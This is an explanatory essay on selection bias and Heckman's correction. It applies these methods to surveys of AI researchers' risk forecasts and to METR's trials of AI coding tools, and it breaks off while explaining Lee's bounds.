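# Selection bias: how non-random data distorts conclusions about AI

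## What selection bias is and how Heckman's correction works

Selection bias is the error that arises when the cases someone sees differ systematically from the cases they want to know about. If mostly enthusiasts answer a poll, it will overstate enthusiasm, and polling more enthusiasts will not help. This is a general statistical problem that economists, epidemiologists and survey researchers have all worked on.

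Selection bias matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because much of the evidence about AI depends on what people choose to take part in or publish. Researchers decide whether to answer a survey about when machines will outperform people, programmers decide whether to join an experiment on AI coding tools, and companies decide which test scores to publish. These choices can make AI look stronger or weaker than it is. For instance, a tool can look less useful in a trial if the people who gain most from it stay out because they refuse to work without it.

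The target population is all the people, tasks or attempts that a conclusion should cover. An indicator R equals 1 for each member whose outcome ends up in the data and 0 for every other member. The process that sets R is the selection mechanism. The average outcome among members with R = 1 may differ from the average for the whole target population. Selection bias is the part of that difference caused by the selection mechanism rather than by chance.

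Selection can enter a study at several points. In sampling, a researcher who takes names only from one conference's author list sets R to 0 for everyone else. A survey has non-response bias if the invited people who do not answer differ from those who do. In self-selection, subjects choose whether to take part or submit something, as when users volunteer to rate a chatbot. Attrition is the loss of people or tasks after a study has begun. Selective reporting happens at the end, when researchers and companies tend to publish successes more often than failures (reporting bias) and sometimes show the best of several results without saying how many there were (cherry-picking).

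Analysts can also cause selection bias through their choice of which records to keep. In *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error*, the economist James Heckman (1977) gave the example of studies that follow married women's work over several years and keep only the women whose families stayed together. Dropping the other women's records has the same statistical effect as self-selection.

### When the data alone can repair the damage

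Suppose a firm asks its programmers how many hours a week an AI assistant saves them, and only some reply. If the only reason for the missing replies is that a mail fault lost a random third of the questionnaires, then whether a programmer replied is unrelated to the hours saved. The missing replies make the average less precise but don't bias it.

Now suppose that junior programmers reply more often than senior ones, but that those who reply are typical of their grade. Grade, a recorded trait, then explains the selection. The firm knows how many programmers it has in each grade, so it can correct the average by weighting, which means counting the under-represented seniors more heavily until the sample has the firm's mix of grades.

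The error is much harder to correct if, among programmers of the same grade, those who save the most time are also the most likely to reply. Selection then depends on the outcome even after controlling for grade, so weighting by grade does not remove the error. The firm cannot correct it from its own data because it does not know how many hours were saved by the programmers who didn't reply. It also cannot tell from the replies whether it has this problem or only an imbalance of grades.

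Following Donald Rubin's 1976 work, statisticians call the mail fault "missing completely at random", the imbalance of grades "missing at random" (a confusing name, since the data are missing at random only within each grade) and the keenness "missing not at random". When data are missing not at random, the analyst needs either a trustworthy figure from another source or an assumption about how the selection works. Without either, the analyst can report no-assumption bounds, which are the lowest and highest values the truth could take whatever the missing cases are like.

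Selection can also create relationships that do not exist in the target population. The best-known example is Berkson's paradox, which the statistician Joseph Berkson described in 1946 using hospital patients. Suppose there are 400 AI models, half of them cheap and half of them accurate, with no connection between the two traits, so that each of the four combinations has 100 models. A website lists every model that is cheap, accurate or both, and leaves out the 100 that are neither. On the site, 100 of the 200 cheap models are accurate, compared with all 100 of the expensive ones. A visitor would find a correlation of −0.5 between the two traits and might well conclude that accuracy costs money, although price and accuracy are unrelated among the full 400 models.

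### How much error a weak selection effect produces

The statistician Xiao-Li Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived an exact expression for the error of a sample mean:

sample mean − population mean = r × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Here r is the correlation between R and the outcome across the whole population, f is the fraction of the population in the data, and σ is the standard deviation of the outcome. The gap between the two means equals the covariance of R and the outcome divided by f. That covariance is r times σ times the standard deviation of R, which is √(f(1 − f)). The algebra holds however the selection works, provided the recorded answers are true.

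Suppose researchers invite about 18,700 people to answer a yes/no question and 2,800 reply, so f = 0.15. The people invited are evenly split, so σ = 0.5. If r is 0.05, the error is 0.05 × 2.38 × 0.5 = 0.06, or 6 percentage points. With that correlation, 16.8% of the "yes" side reply, compared with 13.2% of the "no" side, a difference few researchers would notice. Yet the survey shows 56% for "yes". The standard error of a random sample of 2,800 is about 1 point, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 54% to 58% and excludes the true value of 50%. A random sample of about 70 people would have been as accurate, according to Meng's formula for the effective sample size.

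Collecting more data of the same kind does little to reduce selection bias. Meng showed that, at a fixed r, the error relative to that of a random sample of the same size grows in proportion to the square root of the population size. With r = 0.05, answers from half of the American electorate, about 115 million people, estimate the average no more accurately than a random sample of 400. He estimated r at about −0.005 for people reporting a vote for Donald Trump in a large 2016 election survey. At that value, replies from 1% of eligible voters (2.3 million people) are also about as accurate as a random sample of 400.

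Estimating r requires an outside benchmark, because everyone in the sample has R = 1. For COVID-19 vaccination, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's count of doses provided one. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three surveys with that count. A survey of Facebook users with about 250,000 responses a week overestimated first-dose uptake by 17 percentage points in May 2021 (14 to 20 points, allowing for a 5% error in the official count). Its effective sample size in April was below 10. The Census Bureau's Household Pulse, with about 75,000 responses every two weeks, was 14 points too high (11 to 17). The Axios–Ipsos panel had about 1,000 responses a week, and its confidence intervals contained the official figure in 10 of 11 waves. With roughly 255 million American adults, an r of only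 about 0.01 is enough to produce the Facebook survey's 17-point error.

Weighting did not remove the big surveys' errors. Part of the Facebook survey's error came from not weighting on education or race, but the Census Bureau weighted on both and was still off by more than ten percentage points in late May. This would be expected if vaccinated people were more likely to respond than unvaccinated people of the same age, race and education.

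A reply, *Big data, big problems* (2021), objected that r is a poor guide to a survey's quality, because the framework does not separate sampling bias from other errors, such as wrong answers, and because a survey may be meant to track trends rather than levels. The first objection is fair, and it limits what one can infer about causes. The second is weaker here, because Bradley and colleagues found that the errors grew from a few points in January to 17 in May, which distorts the trend too. The pattern also appeared in India, where, according to *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2024), a survey with a median of 25,000 responses overestimated uptake by 37% on average, and one with 2,700 by 14%.

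### Heckman's model

Meng's identity gives the size of the error once r is known, but most studies have no official count from which to calculate it. Heckman instead modeled the selection itself. He presented this method in the 1977 working paper, which *Econometrica* published in 1979, and applied it to the work and wages of married women. Economists could observe wages only for women who had jobs, and those women were unlikely to be typical of all women.

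The model has two equations. The outcome equation holds for everyone in the target population, whether or not the outcome is visible:

Y = Xβ + ε

X stands for recorded traits such as schooling, β for their effects, and ε for everything else that moves the outcome, with standard deviation σ. The selection equation governs who enters the data. A case enters when

Zγ + u > 0

where Z is a list of recorded traits that affect selection, γ their effects, and u everything unrecorded that pushes a case in or out, with standard deviation 1. Heckman assumed that ε and u jointly follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with correlation ρ. This ρ is a different quantity from Meng's r: it links the unrecorded parts of the outcome and of selection, after the recorded traits have done their work.

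If ρ is positive, the cases that enter tend to have high values of ε. Under the normal assumption the average outcome among them is

Xβ + ρσλ, with λ = φ(Zγ)/Φ(Zγ)

Here φ is the height of the standard normal curve at a given point, and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of that point, which is also the probability that the case enters the data. λ, called the inverse Mills ratio, is close to zero when entry is nearly certain and rises as entry becomes less likely. The figures below use σ = 10 and ρ = 0.5.

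| Share of cases selected | λ | Error of the selected mean (ρσλ) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.20 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 0.80 | 4.0 |
| 15% | 1.55 | 7.8 |
| 5% | 2.06 | 10.3 |

A ρ of 0.5 indicates strong selection. When 15% of cases are selected, it corresponds to a Meng correlation of about 0.33, far above the 0.05 in the survey example.

The error also distorts comparisons between groups. Suppose experts score 10 points higher than novices on average, and half of the experts but only 15% of the novices enter the data. The experts' mean in the data is then 4.0 points too high and the novices' is 7.8 points too high, so the measured gap is 6.2 points instead of 10. The few novices who got in needed an unusually strong unrecorded push, and when ρ is positive, that push tends to come with a high score. This is Berkson's paradox again, with experience and the unrecorded push as the two traits.

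Small children make a woman less likely to take a job. Heckman also warned that even if they have no effect on the wage she could earn, a regression on working women alone may show that mothers earn less, or more, because the number of children is correlated with the missing λ. He therefore treated selection bias as a case of omitted-variable bias, the error that comes from leaving a relevant variable out of a regression. His correction estimates λ and includes it in the regression.

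Heckman did this in two steps. First, the analyst takes all the cases, including those with no visible outcome, and fits a probit regression, a standard model for yes/no outcomes, to predict R from Z. The fitted values give a λ for every case. Second, the analyst takes only the cases with a visible outcome and regresses Y on X and λ by ordinary least squares. The coefficient on λ estimates ρσ, which would be 5 in the example above, and the coefficients on X are free of the selection error if the assumptions hold. The standard errors need adjusting because λ is itself an estimate. Fitting both equations at once by maximum likelihood is more precise, but Toomet and Henningsen (2008) note in *Sample Selection Models in R* that in 1976 this cost $700 of computer time, compared with $15 for the two steps.

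The first step, estimating each case's chance of selection, requires records on the cases that were not selected. Survey organisers usually have these because they know whom they invited. A reader of published benchmark scores does not know which results went unpublished, so they cannot estimate the chance of selection without other information.

The amount of selection bias in a sample can depend on what is being estimated. When Heckman applied the method to 1,735 married women, 812 of whom had worked in 1966, he found important selection bias in the estimates of hours worked but little in the estimates of hourly wages.

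### Why the correction needs an excluded variable

The correction works best when Z contains a variable that affects selection but has no direct effect on the outcome. Econometricians call this requirement an exclusion restriction. A survey reminder sent to a random half of invitees would meet it if the reminder does not change anyone's answer.

Suppose 50% of the people who get the reminder respond and 15% of the others do. Respondents who got the reminder score 64.0 on average, and respondents who didn't score 67.8. Because chance decided who got a reminder, the true averages of the two groups must be the same, and the gap of 3.8 can only come from selection. The two values of λ differ by 0.76, so ρσ is 3.8/0.76 = 5. Subtracting 5 × 0.80 from 64.0 gives a true average of 60, which is lower than the average among respondents in either group.

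Without the reminder, the analyst has no variable that affects who responds but not their scores. If experts respond at 50% and novices at 15%, a gap between their averages could reflect selection, a real difference in scores, or both. In principle the analyst can still separate the two, because λ is a curve and the effect of X is a straight line, but in practice the curve is nearly straight. Between a 5% and a 50% chance of selection, λ falls from 2.06 to 0.80, and halfway along, a straight line would give 1.43 where the true value is 1.38. *Copula based generalized additive models with non-random sample selection* (2015) gives this near-linearity as the reason applied work needs an excluded variable. When λ is almost a copy of X, the regression cannot separate their effects, a problem known as collinearity, and the standard errors grow.

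Good excluded variables are scarce. Toomet and Henningsen point out that the two requirements are hard to meet together, since most things that strongly affect selection also affect the outcome. In *Is the Magic Still There*, Bushway, Johnson and Slocum (2007) reviewed 25 articles in the journal *Criminology* that used some form of Heckman's method and found potentially valid excluded variables in only four. Many of the others had also computed the correction incorrectly.

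The correction also depends on the assumption of normality. If u in the reminder example has a flat distribution instead of a normal one, and the average of ε changes linearly with u, the same two averages, 64.0 and 67.8, imply a true average of 58.6 instead of 60. The shift is modest because the example has a strong excluded variable. Without one, the answer depends almost entirely on the assumed shape of the distribution. *On testing sample selection bias under the multicollinearity problem* (Yamagata and Orme, 2005) used simulations to show that, under severe collinearity, non-normal errors can cause maximum likelihood to falsely indicate severe selection bias.

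Defenders of the method accept much of this criticism but dispute how widely it applies. Puhani (2000), in *The Heckman Correction for Sample Selection and Its Critique*, concluded from a survey of simulation studies that the two-step method gives reasonable results when collinearity is absent, but that plain least squares on the selected cases is more robust when it is present. Analysts can check for collinearity before choosing between them. On normality, *Bayesian Robust Inference of Sample Selection Using Selection-t Models* (2014) describes the two-step version as robust to departures from joint normality, though less precise than maximum likelihood. Bastos, Barreto-Souza and Genton (2020), in *A Generalized Heckman Model With Varying Sample Selection Bias and Dispersion Parameters*, reanalysed medical spending data that critics often use to show the model's fragility. They argue that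 the problem may be the assumption that selection is equally strong for everyone, and they let its strength vary with recorded traits. *Point-Identifying Semiparametric Sample Selection Models with No Excluded Variable* (2025) proposed a class of models that can work without an excluded variable by relaxing both the normality assumption and the straight-line form of the selection equation.

The defenders' best argument may be that leaving λ out of the regression also makes an assumption, namely that ρσ is zero, and that zero is often the least believable value when people chose whether to take part in the study. But a correction without a credible excluded variable can be worse than none, and Bushway and colleagues seem right to call the method appropriate in some cases and "not a magic solution". An analyst without such a variable can still use the formula by choosing a range for ρ and reporting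 how far the result moves. With σ = 10 and 15% of cases selected, each change of 0.1 in ρ shifts the estimated mean by about 1.6 points. Anyone who thinks ρ could lie between −0.2 and 0.5 should therefore allow for a true mean anywhere from 3.1 points above the observed mean to 7.8 points below it.

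## Who answers surveys of AI experts

In October 2023 the research group AI Impacts emailed almost everyone who had published at six leading AI venues the year before. It asked them when machines would outperform people and what would follow. News reports focused on the median respondent's estimate of a 5% chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction or something comparably bad. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published the full results of this Expert Survey on Progress in AI as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in October 2025. Only 15% of those invited had answered, and critics doubt that the respondents were typical.

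The organisers collected about 21,800 names from papers published in 2022 by five conferences and one journal, found working email addresses for 18,459 of them, and received 2,778 responses. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", to make it harder for people to decide whether to take part based on their views about risk. It offered $50 for a questionnaire that took about 16 minutes, and the organisers sent at least four reminders. Of those who answered anything, 95% finished, so people dropping out partway can explain very little, and any serious bias has to come from the 85% who never replied.

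In October 2023, the respondents as a group gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, 13 years sooner than in the 2022 survey. AI Impacts ran another round in 2024 and was still promising the results at the end of October 2025, but none seem to have appeared since. Although its forecasts are now dated, the 2023 survey is still the best case for studying non-response, because its organisers looked into who had not answered.

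### What weighting can correct

Grace and colleagues looked up public information on random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Authors with at least 1,000 citations responded at 69% of the overall rate, and people in Asia at 84%. The paper's abstract says that most groups responded at similar rates, which understates the gap for people in industry.

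Unequal response rates bias a result only if the groups also hold different opinions. When they do, weighting can help. For example, a survey might invite 1,000 researchers in industry and 1,000 in universities. In industry, 10% reply, and 30% of those say yes to some question. In universities, 20% reply, and 60% of those say yes. The survey then has 30 yes answers from industry and 120 from universities, which together make up 50% of the 300 replies. Because industry researchers were half as likely to reply, weighting counts each of their answers twice, and the share of yes answers falls to 45%.

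The weighted share of 45% is wrong if opinion also affects who replies within a group. Suppose that 500 university researchers would say yes and 24% of them reply, while another 500 would say no and 16% of them reply. The survey then receives 120 yes answers and 80 no answers from universities. These are the same answers as before, so the weighted share is still 45%, but the true share is 40%.

Weighting the 2023 survey's responses by respondents' recorded traits would probably change the results little. Among respondents with at least 1,000 citations, 59.0% gave at least a 5% chance to "extremely bad" long-run outcomes, compared with 57.8% of all respondents, so giving highly cited respondents more weight would raise the overall figure by less than 1.2 points. Respondents in academia and industry had the same median. Respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected machines to outperform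 people 11 years sooner than the others did, and their median probability of extinction was higher. If anything, the low response from Asia made the survey's results a little too reassuring. It remains unclear whether people's opinions affected whether they replied.

### How strong the bias would have to be

Only 15% of the people invited answered the survey, and 57.8% of those respondents gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes. They make up about 9% of everyone invited. Without any assumptions about the non-respondents, the share of all invitees who hold this view could be anywhere from 9%, if no non-respondents agreed, to 94%, if all of them did.

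A more useful approach is to calculate how much higher the response rate of worried researchers would have to be for the result to change. If the true share of worried researchers were 50%, about 9,230 of those invited would be on each side. Replies came from 1,606 worried researchers and 1,172 others, so the response rates would be 17.4% and 12.7%. Worried researchers would then have been about 1.37 times as likely to respond as the rest, which corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.07 in Meng's identity. More generally, if s is the worried share in the survey and k is the ratio of the two response rates, the true share is s/(s + k(1 − s)). The table applies this formula to two results, counting researchers as "worried" if they gave at least the probability at the head of the column.

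| How readily the worried answered, relative to the rest | True share giving at least 5% | True share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.67 times | 67% | 48% |
| Equally | 58% | 38% |
| 1.37 times | 50% | 31% |
| 1.5 times | 48% | 29% |
| 2 times | 41% | 23% |
| 3 times | 31% | 17% |

The 5% median is no more robust than the 57.8% figure. It means only that at least half of the respondents gave 5% or more, so it would also fall below 5% once the ratio passed 1.37.

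A ratio of that size is not unusual. Academics were more than 1.5 times as likely to answer this survey as people in industry. But a person's job affects how much spare time they have and how much $50 matters to them. It is less obvious why views about extinction would affect response rates as much, since the invitation didn't mention the subject.

### The dispute over the non-respondents

Readers debated this on the Effective Altruism Forum, under AI Impacts' post announcing the results. A commenter named lilly thought that researchers unconcerned about AI risk might not have opened the survey, and noted that some leading medical journals want response rates above 60%. Another commenter replied that for the true share giving at least 10% to be 20% rather than the reported figure of roughly 40%, worried researchers would have to have been about three times as likely to answer as the others.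 The commenter found this implausible for a survey about "progress in AI" and considered a factor of about 1.5 in either direction more realistic, which would mean the true share could be 30% or 50%.

That guess is reasonable, but at 1.5 the share giving at least a 5% chance drops to 48%, so even on this defender's estimate the survey cannot show that most AI researchers held that view. The survey still makes it hard to believe that only a few did.

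Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes two people who did not answer the survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined because he thought many of them took an "AI-doomer" perspective. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the company Hugging Face, said she generally ignores emails from strangers asking her to do more work. Refusals like Dietterich's would directly bias the answers about risk, while non-responses like Mitchell's would do so only if busy people have different views. Mitchell also objected that the survey had left out the main conferences on AI ethics. This objection concerns the choice of target population, so it would apply even if everyone invited had replied.

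The survey's records can be used to estimate the most that refusals like Dietterich's could have skewed the result among people who opened the questionnaire. Besides the 2,778 respondents, 492 people opened it and answered nothing. If all 492 would have put the probability of extremely bad outcomes below 5%, the share of people who opened it and put the probability at 5% or more would be 49% instead of 57.8%.

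Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replied to the critics in AI Impacts' *FAQ* of October 2025. People who opened the questionnaire could see only three pages before having to answer a question, and only the third mentioned human extinction. In 2022 she had varied the logos and affiliations on the invitation, including that of an institute known for its concern about AI risk, and saw no systematic effect on response, although she says this was not a careful experiment. In 2024 she provided a link where people who declined the survey could explain why. Twelve did, and two of them mentioned effects they expected from such research, such as more attention to long-term risks at the expense of other problems. Grace suggested that opinion might account for something like 10% of non-response at most, though twelve volunteers are a poor basis for that estimate. If 10% of the non-respondents stayed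 away because they were sceptics, and everyone else resembled the respondents, the share giving at least a 5% chance would be 53%.

Her main evidence comes from respondents who had thought "very little" or "a little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. They had discussed the subject a few times at most, so it is unlikely to have been their reason for taking part. Their median probability of extinction or similar disempowerment was 5%, the same as for the whole sample. This is good evidence that the overall median was not the result of committed worriers taking part. It is weaker evidence about well-informed sceptics who refused to take part, since their answers are still missing when the most engaged respondents are excluded.

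The paper also reports a comparison that seems to point the other way, in which 71% of respondents who had thought a lot about the subject gave extremely bad outcomes more than a 10% chance, compared with 34% of those who had thought little. These figures cannot be right as printed, because the same paper gives a median of 5% for both groups on the same question, which is impossible if 71% of one group answered above 10%. On the separate questions about extinction, the gap is smaller but runs in the same direction, with medians of 9% for those who had thought a lot and 5% for those who had thought little.

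This gap could have several causes. Grace and colleagues point out that studying the arguments may make people more worried, or worried people may study the arguments more. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, favoured the first explanation after finding that the least concerned of 111 experts were also the least familiar with AI safety concepts. But most of the safety researchers in that sample came from a single fellowship programme, and adding a worried, well-read group to a sample of machine-learning authors helps create the correlation. Non-response could also produce the gap. If well-informed sceptics tend to refuse surveys, as Dietterich did, the well-informed people who respond will be more worried than well-informed researchers as a whole.

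### What the payment trial could have shown

Before its main mailing, AI Impacts offered $50 to a random 5% of the addresses and nothing to another random 5%, which was the start of a direct test for selection bias. Like a randomly sent reminder, the offer is the kind of excluded variable that Heckman's correction needs, because $50 could affect who responds but is unlikely to change what anyone thinks about extinction.

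The paid group responded at a much higher rate, and within days AI Impacts extended the offer to everyone, including the unpaid group. Only the earliest replies therefore allow a clean comparison, and each group had only about 1,000 people. If 8% of the unpaid group and 15% of the paid group had replied by then, under Heckman's assumptions, selection strong enough to bring the true share down to half would make the two groups' answers differ by about 1.5 percentage points. The standard error of that difference would be about 7 points. Leaving half of the whole sample unpaid would have reduced the standard error to roughly 2 points, which is still too large to detect such a difference reliably.

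To have a real chance of detecting non-response bias, a test would need one group with a far higher response rate. AI Impacts suggests paying some people much more than $50, but Grace had said in the forum discussion that offering $100 had, if anything, lowered the response rate. Telephone calls or personal approaches to a few hundred randomly chosen non-respondents might work better.

### Other ways of recruiting experts

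An earlier survey, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), polled four groups in 2012 and 2013 and received 170 answers to 549 invitations. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a well-known critic of AI research, refused, saying "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." To learn what non-respondents thought, Müller and Bostrom picked 28 of them at random from two of the groups and pressed them by personal email to answer. The three who did all expected human-level AI sooner than the average for their group, and Müller and Bostrom found no sign that non-respondents expected it later. The design was sound, since a random sample of non-respondents can represent all of them if nearly everyone in it answers. But 25 of the 28 did not answer, so the follow-up was also open to non-response bias.

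The survey's overall results also depended heavily on how many people from each group replied. Participants in two conferences on artificial general intelligence (AI with broad, human-like abilities) were a fifth of the people invited but gave two fifths of the answers. On average, they put the chance of an "extremely bad" outcome at 24%, compared with 8% among the most-cited AI authors and 6% among members of a Greek AI association. Weighting each group by the number invited would lower the overall average from 18% to about 12%. Even that figure describes only this mix of four groups, which nobody set out to study as a population.

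In *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues describe an unpaid survey to which they invited 99,516 authors of AI-related preprints in the summer of 2024. They report a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the questionnaire. The 4,260 responses they analysed, first published in the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), represent about 4% of those invited. They accept that some self-selection is likely.

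Only 3% of the respondents named existential risk when asked what worried them most about AI. Responsible AI UK's article about the survey, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, answered in its headline that they apparently were not. But someone can think AI has a 5% chance of ending in catastrophe and still worry more about misinformation. The 2023 respondents are an example. Of those asked, 86% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, a higher share than for any other scenario on the list. The two surveys may therefore have reached people with similar opinions but asked them different questions.

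The 2023 survey shows how much the choice of question can affect forecasts. Respondents were randomly assigned to estimate when machines would be able to do either all tasks or all occupations. The date with a 50% chance was 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. Because the assignment was random, self-selection cannot explain the 69-year gap.

Polls that ask different groups nearly the same question can get very different answers. In February 2026, 59 people due to attend a summit on existential risk gave a median probability of 25% that humanity would go extinct or be permanently disempowered before 2100. The 2023 survey's questions about extinction and disempowerment had medians of 5% or 10%, depending on the version. Most of the difference probably comes from who was asked, although the polls were also separated by more than two years of AI progress. People rarely make a career of preventing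 a catastrophe that they consider very unlikely, so this selection effect would have remained even if everyone at the summit had responded.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) differs from the 2023 survey in both respects. It regularly questions an invited panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and forecasters with strong track records. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) defines an AI-related catastrophe as one that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The median expert put the chance of this happening by 2100 at 10% if AI progresses rapidly up to 2030, and at 2% if it progresses slowly. The definition excludes a permanent loss of human control in which few people die, which the 2023 survey included, so neither number shows whether the LEAP experts are more worried than the 2023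 respondents.

A standing panel is better suited to measuring change, because researchers can compare the same people's answers over time. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compared answers from the 264 experts and forecasters who completed both the first wave, in summer 2025, and the eighth, in spring 2026. On a scale of technological importance where electricity ranks 8, the experts' average expectation for AI's impact by 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06. New panel members cannot have caused that rise. However, it could overstate or understate the change across the original panel if members who stopped answering changed their minds differently from those who stayed.

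## Who joins and who drops out of trials of AI tools

A randomised trial measures what happens when people use AI, whereas a survey collects their beliefs about it. Suppose developers submit 200 programming tasks, and a coin flip decides for each one whether they may use AI. Hard tasks are equally likely to end up in either group, so any difference in average completion time must come from AI or from chance. If the developers chose for themselves, they might use AI mainly for tedious tasks, and nobody could separate the effect of the tool from that of the task.

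Random assignment doesn't affect which people and tasks enter the trial. If the tasks that would gain most from AI don't enter, the trial can correctly measure the average saving on the tasks it includes and still understate the average across all of the developers' work. Meng's identity also gives the size of that error, with each task's saving as the outcome. Unequal drop-out after assignment can make the result wrong even for the tasks that entered. For example, if developers abandon hard tasks only when they can't use AI, the tasks remaining in the two groups are no longer comparable.

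### METR's two trials of experienced developers

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran into both problems. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) reported its first trial in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. The 16 developers in the trial worked on large open-source projects that they had contributed to for five years on average. They listed tasks of up to about two hours and forecast how long each would take with and without AI, before learning which tasks allowed AI. METR paid them $150 an hour. Across 246 completed tasks, those with AI allowed took 19% longer (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had forecast that AI would reduce the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they still believed that it had done so by 20%.

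Becker and colleagues noted that heavy users of AI might have declined to join their trial to avoid working without it on half of their tasks. Nobody mentioned this concern during recruitment, but one participant said afterwards that they would probably not join another such trial for that reason.

A second trial began in August 2025, by which time many developers had started using agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which can carry out a programming task with little supervision. Ten of the original developers returned and 47 new ones joined, this time for $50 an hour. The data cover more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimated that AI changed completion time by −18% for the returning developers (−38% to +9%) and by −4% for the new ones (−15% to +9%). Both intervals include zero, and they overlap so much that the two groups may not differ.

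The move from +19% to −18% may not be a real reversal, because the first figure covers all 16 original developers and the second only the ten who came back. A fair comparison would need the early result for those same ten. Even that would assume that they submitted the same kinds of task both times, and METR had reason to think they had not. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (February 2026) called the new data an unreliable signal of how much AI was helping.

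### Which way each kind of selection pushes

More developers than before told METR that they did not want to do half of their work without AI, so the trial was missing the people who expected the most from AI. The measured time saving is therefore too small if those people also gain the most from AI. They probably do, but this is unproven, and developers in the first trial were wrong about whether AI saved them any time.

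The case is stronger for withheld tasks. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. In the first trial, developers' forecasts were far too optimistic on average, but they still helped predict where AI helped more. Becker and colleagues found no slowdown on the tasks with the largest forecast savings, and the slowdown grew as the forecast saving shrank. AI therefore probably helps more than usual on the tasks that developers withhold because they expect it to help a lot, and leaving those tasks out makes the measured saving too small.

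The effect of the pay cut is harder to judge. METR thinks it contributed to the selection, and $50 makes up for less of the tedium of working by hand than $150 did, which would push the estimate down. But lower pay may also have put off busy developers regardless of what they thought of AI, and it is unclear whether those developers would have gained more or less than the others. METR cut the pay for everyone while the tools were also improving, so the effects of the two changes are mixed together in the data. If METR had offered $150 to a random half of the people it invited, pay could have served as the excluded variable that Heckman's correction needs.

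Some developers were also less likely to finish a task if they could not use AI for it, and one finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. If developers gave up on tasks that were going slowly, the finished tasks without AI would be unusually quick, and the study would understate the time AI saves. If they skipped quick but dull tasks, it would overstate the time saved. METR did not report how many tasks were left unfinished, and considered this problem less severe than the refusals and withheld tasks.

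METR concluded that its estimates were probably a lower bound on the true effect, though it noted that selection seemed to affect only a minority of developers and tasks. Withholding even a minority of tasks can change an estimate a lot. Suppose a developer has work that would take 60 hours without AI. She submits 40 hours of it, on which AI saves 4%, or 1.6 hours. She withholds the other 20 hours, on which AI would save half, or 10 hours. The trial would measure a saving of 4%, but AI would save 11.6 hours out of the full 60, or about 19%.

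The answer depends heavily on both invented numbers. If the withheld tasks made up a tenth of the work and AI saved 25% on them, the true saving would be only 6%. The answer also depends on how the withheld share is measured. If the withheld tasks take up a third of the hours she actually works with AI, they would take up about half of her hours without it, and the true saving is about 27%. A survey asking developers what share of their work they held back would have to specify whether to count hours with AI or hours without it.

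Some of the missing savings may not be real. One developer told METR that they avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take them 20 hours without it. If they would never have spent 20 hours on such a task, AI did not save them 18 hours but made the task worth doing. In *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026), METR distinguishes the gain on old tasks from the gain on new ones. The trial probably understates how much AI speeds up the work developers now do, but this does not show how much it understates AI's value to them.

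Surveys can reach developers who refuse to work without AI, but they have selection problems too. In METR's (2026) survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, the median respondent thought AI made them three times as fast, while median estimates of how much it raised the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded. METR's own staff, who responded much more readily and knew about the first trial, reported smaller gains in value than any other subgroup.

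### What a reanalysis can recover

In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) looked for signs of the missing savings in the data METR published. Across the whole sample, AI reduced completion time by 6%. The reduction was 12% on tasks that developers had expected to take at least an hour longer without AI, and 5% on the rest. The largest estimated saving for any one developer was 25%. TFD then assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that the missing half resembled those observed with the largest savings, which gave an overall saving of about 20%.

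The gap between 12% and 5% supports METR's view of the direction of the bias, although TFD did not report how uncertain the gap was and chose the one-hour cutoff partly because it produced a large gap. The 20% figure is much weaker evidence, because TFD deliberately leaned towards high values and the largest of many noisy estimates tends to be too large. But the tasks developers refused to submit could have larger savings than any task in the data. TFD presented the 20% figure only as a rough guide to how much selection might matter.

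A reanalysis of the first trial, *modelling variation in the metr uplift study*, considered how results might differ if other researchers repeated it with other participants and methods. It gave a probability of 66% to 79% that AI slowed developers down on average across such trials, depending on the prior assumptions. Because there was only one trial to analyse, the estimate of variation between trials came almost entirely from those assumptions, some of which drew on trials in medicine and economics. Still, the interval of +2% to +39% describes the uncertainty for one group of 16 developers, and the uncertainty about developers in general is probably greater.

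### Lee's bounds for unequal drop-out

When people or tasks drop out after random assignment, the analyst at least knows how many each group lost. Bounds that assume nothing about the missing cases are of little use for completion times, because an unfinished task could have taken any length of time. The economist David Lee proposed narrower bounds in 2009, and *Generalized Lee Bounds* (2020) restates and extends them. Lee's bounds apply only to the cases that would have stayed in the data under either assignment.

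Suppose each group starts with 100 tasks, and developers finish 95 with AI and 80 without. Lee's method assumes that developers would finish with AI any task they would finish without it. About 80 of the 95 are then tasks they would have finished either way, and they finished the other 15 only because they had AI. Nobody can tell which 15, so the analyst drops the 15 slowest, then puts them back and drops the 15 quickest.

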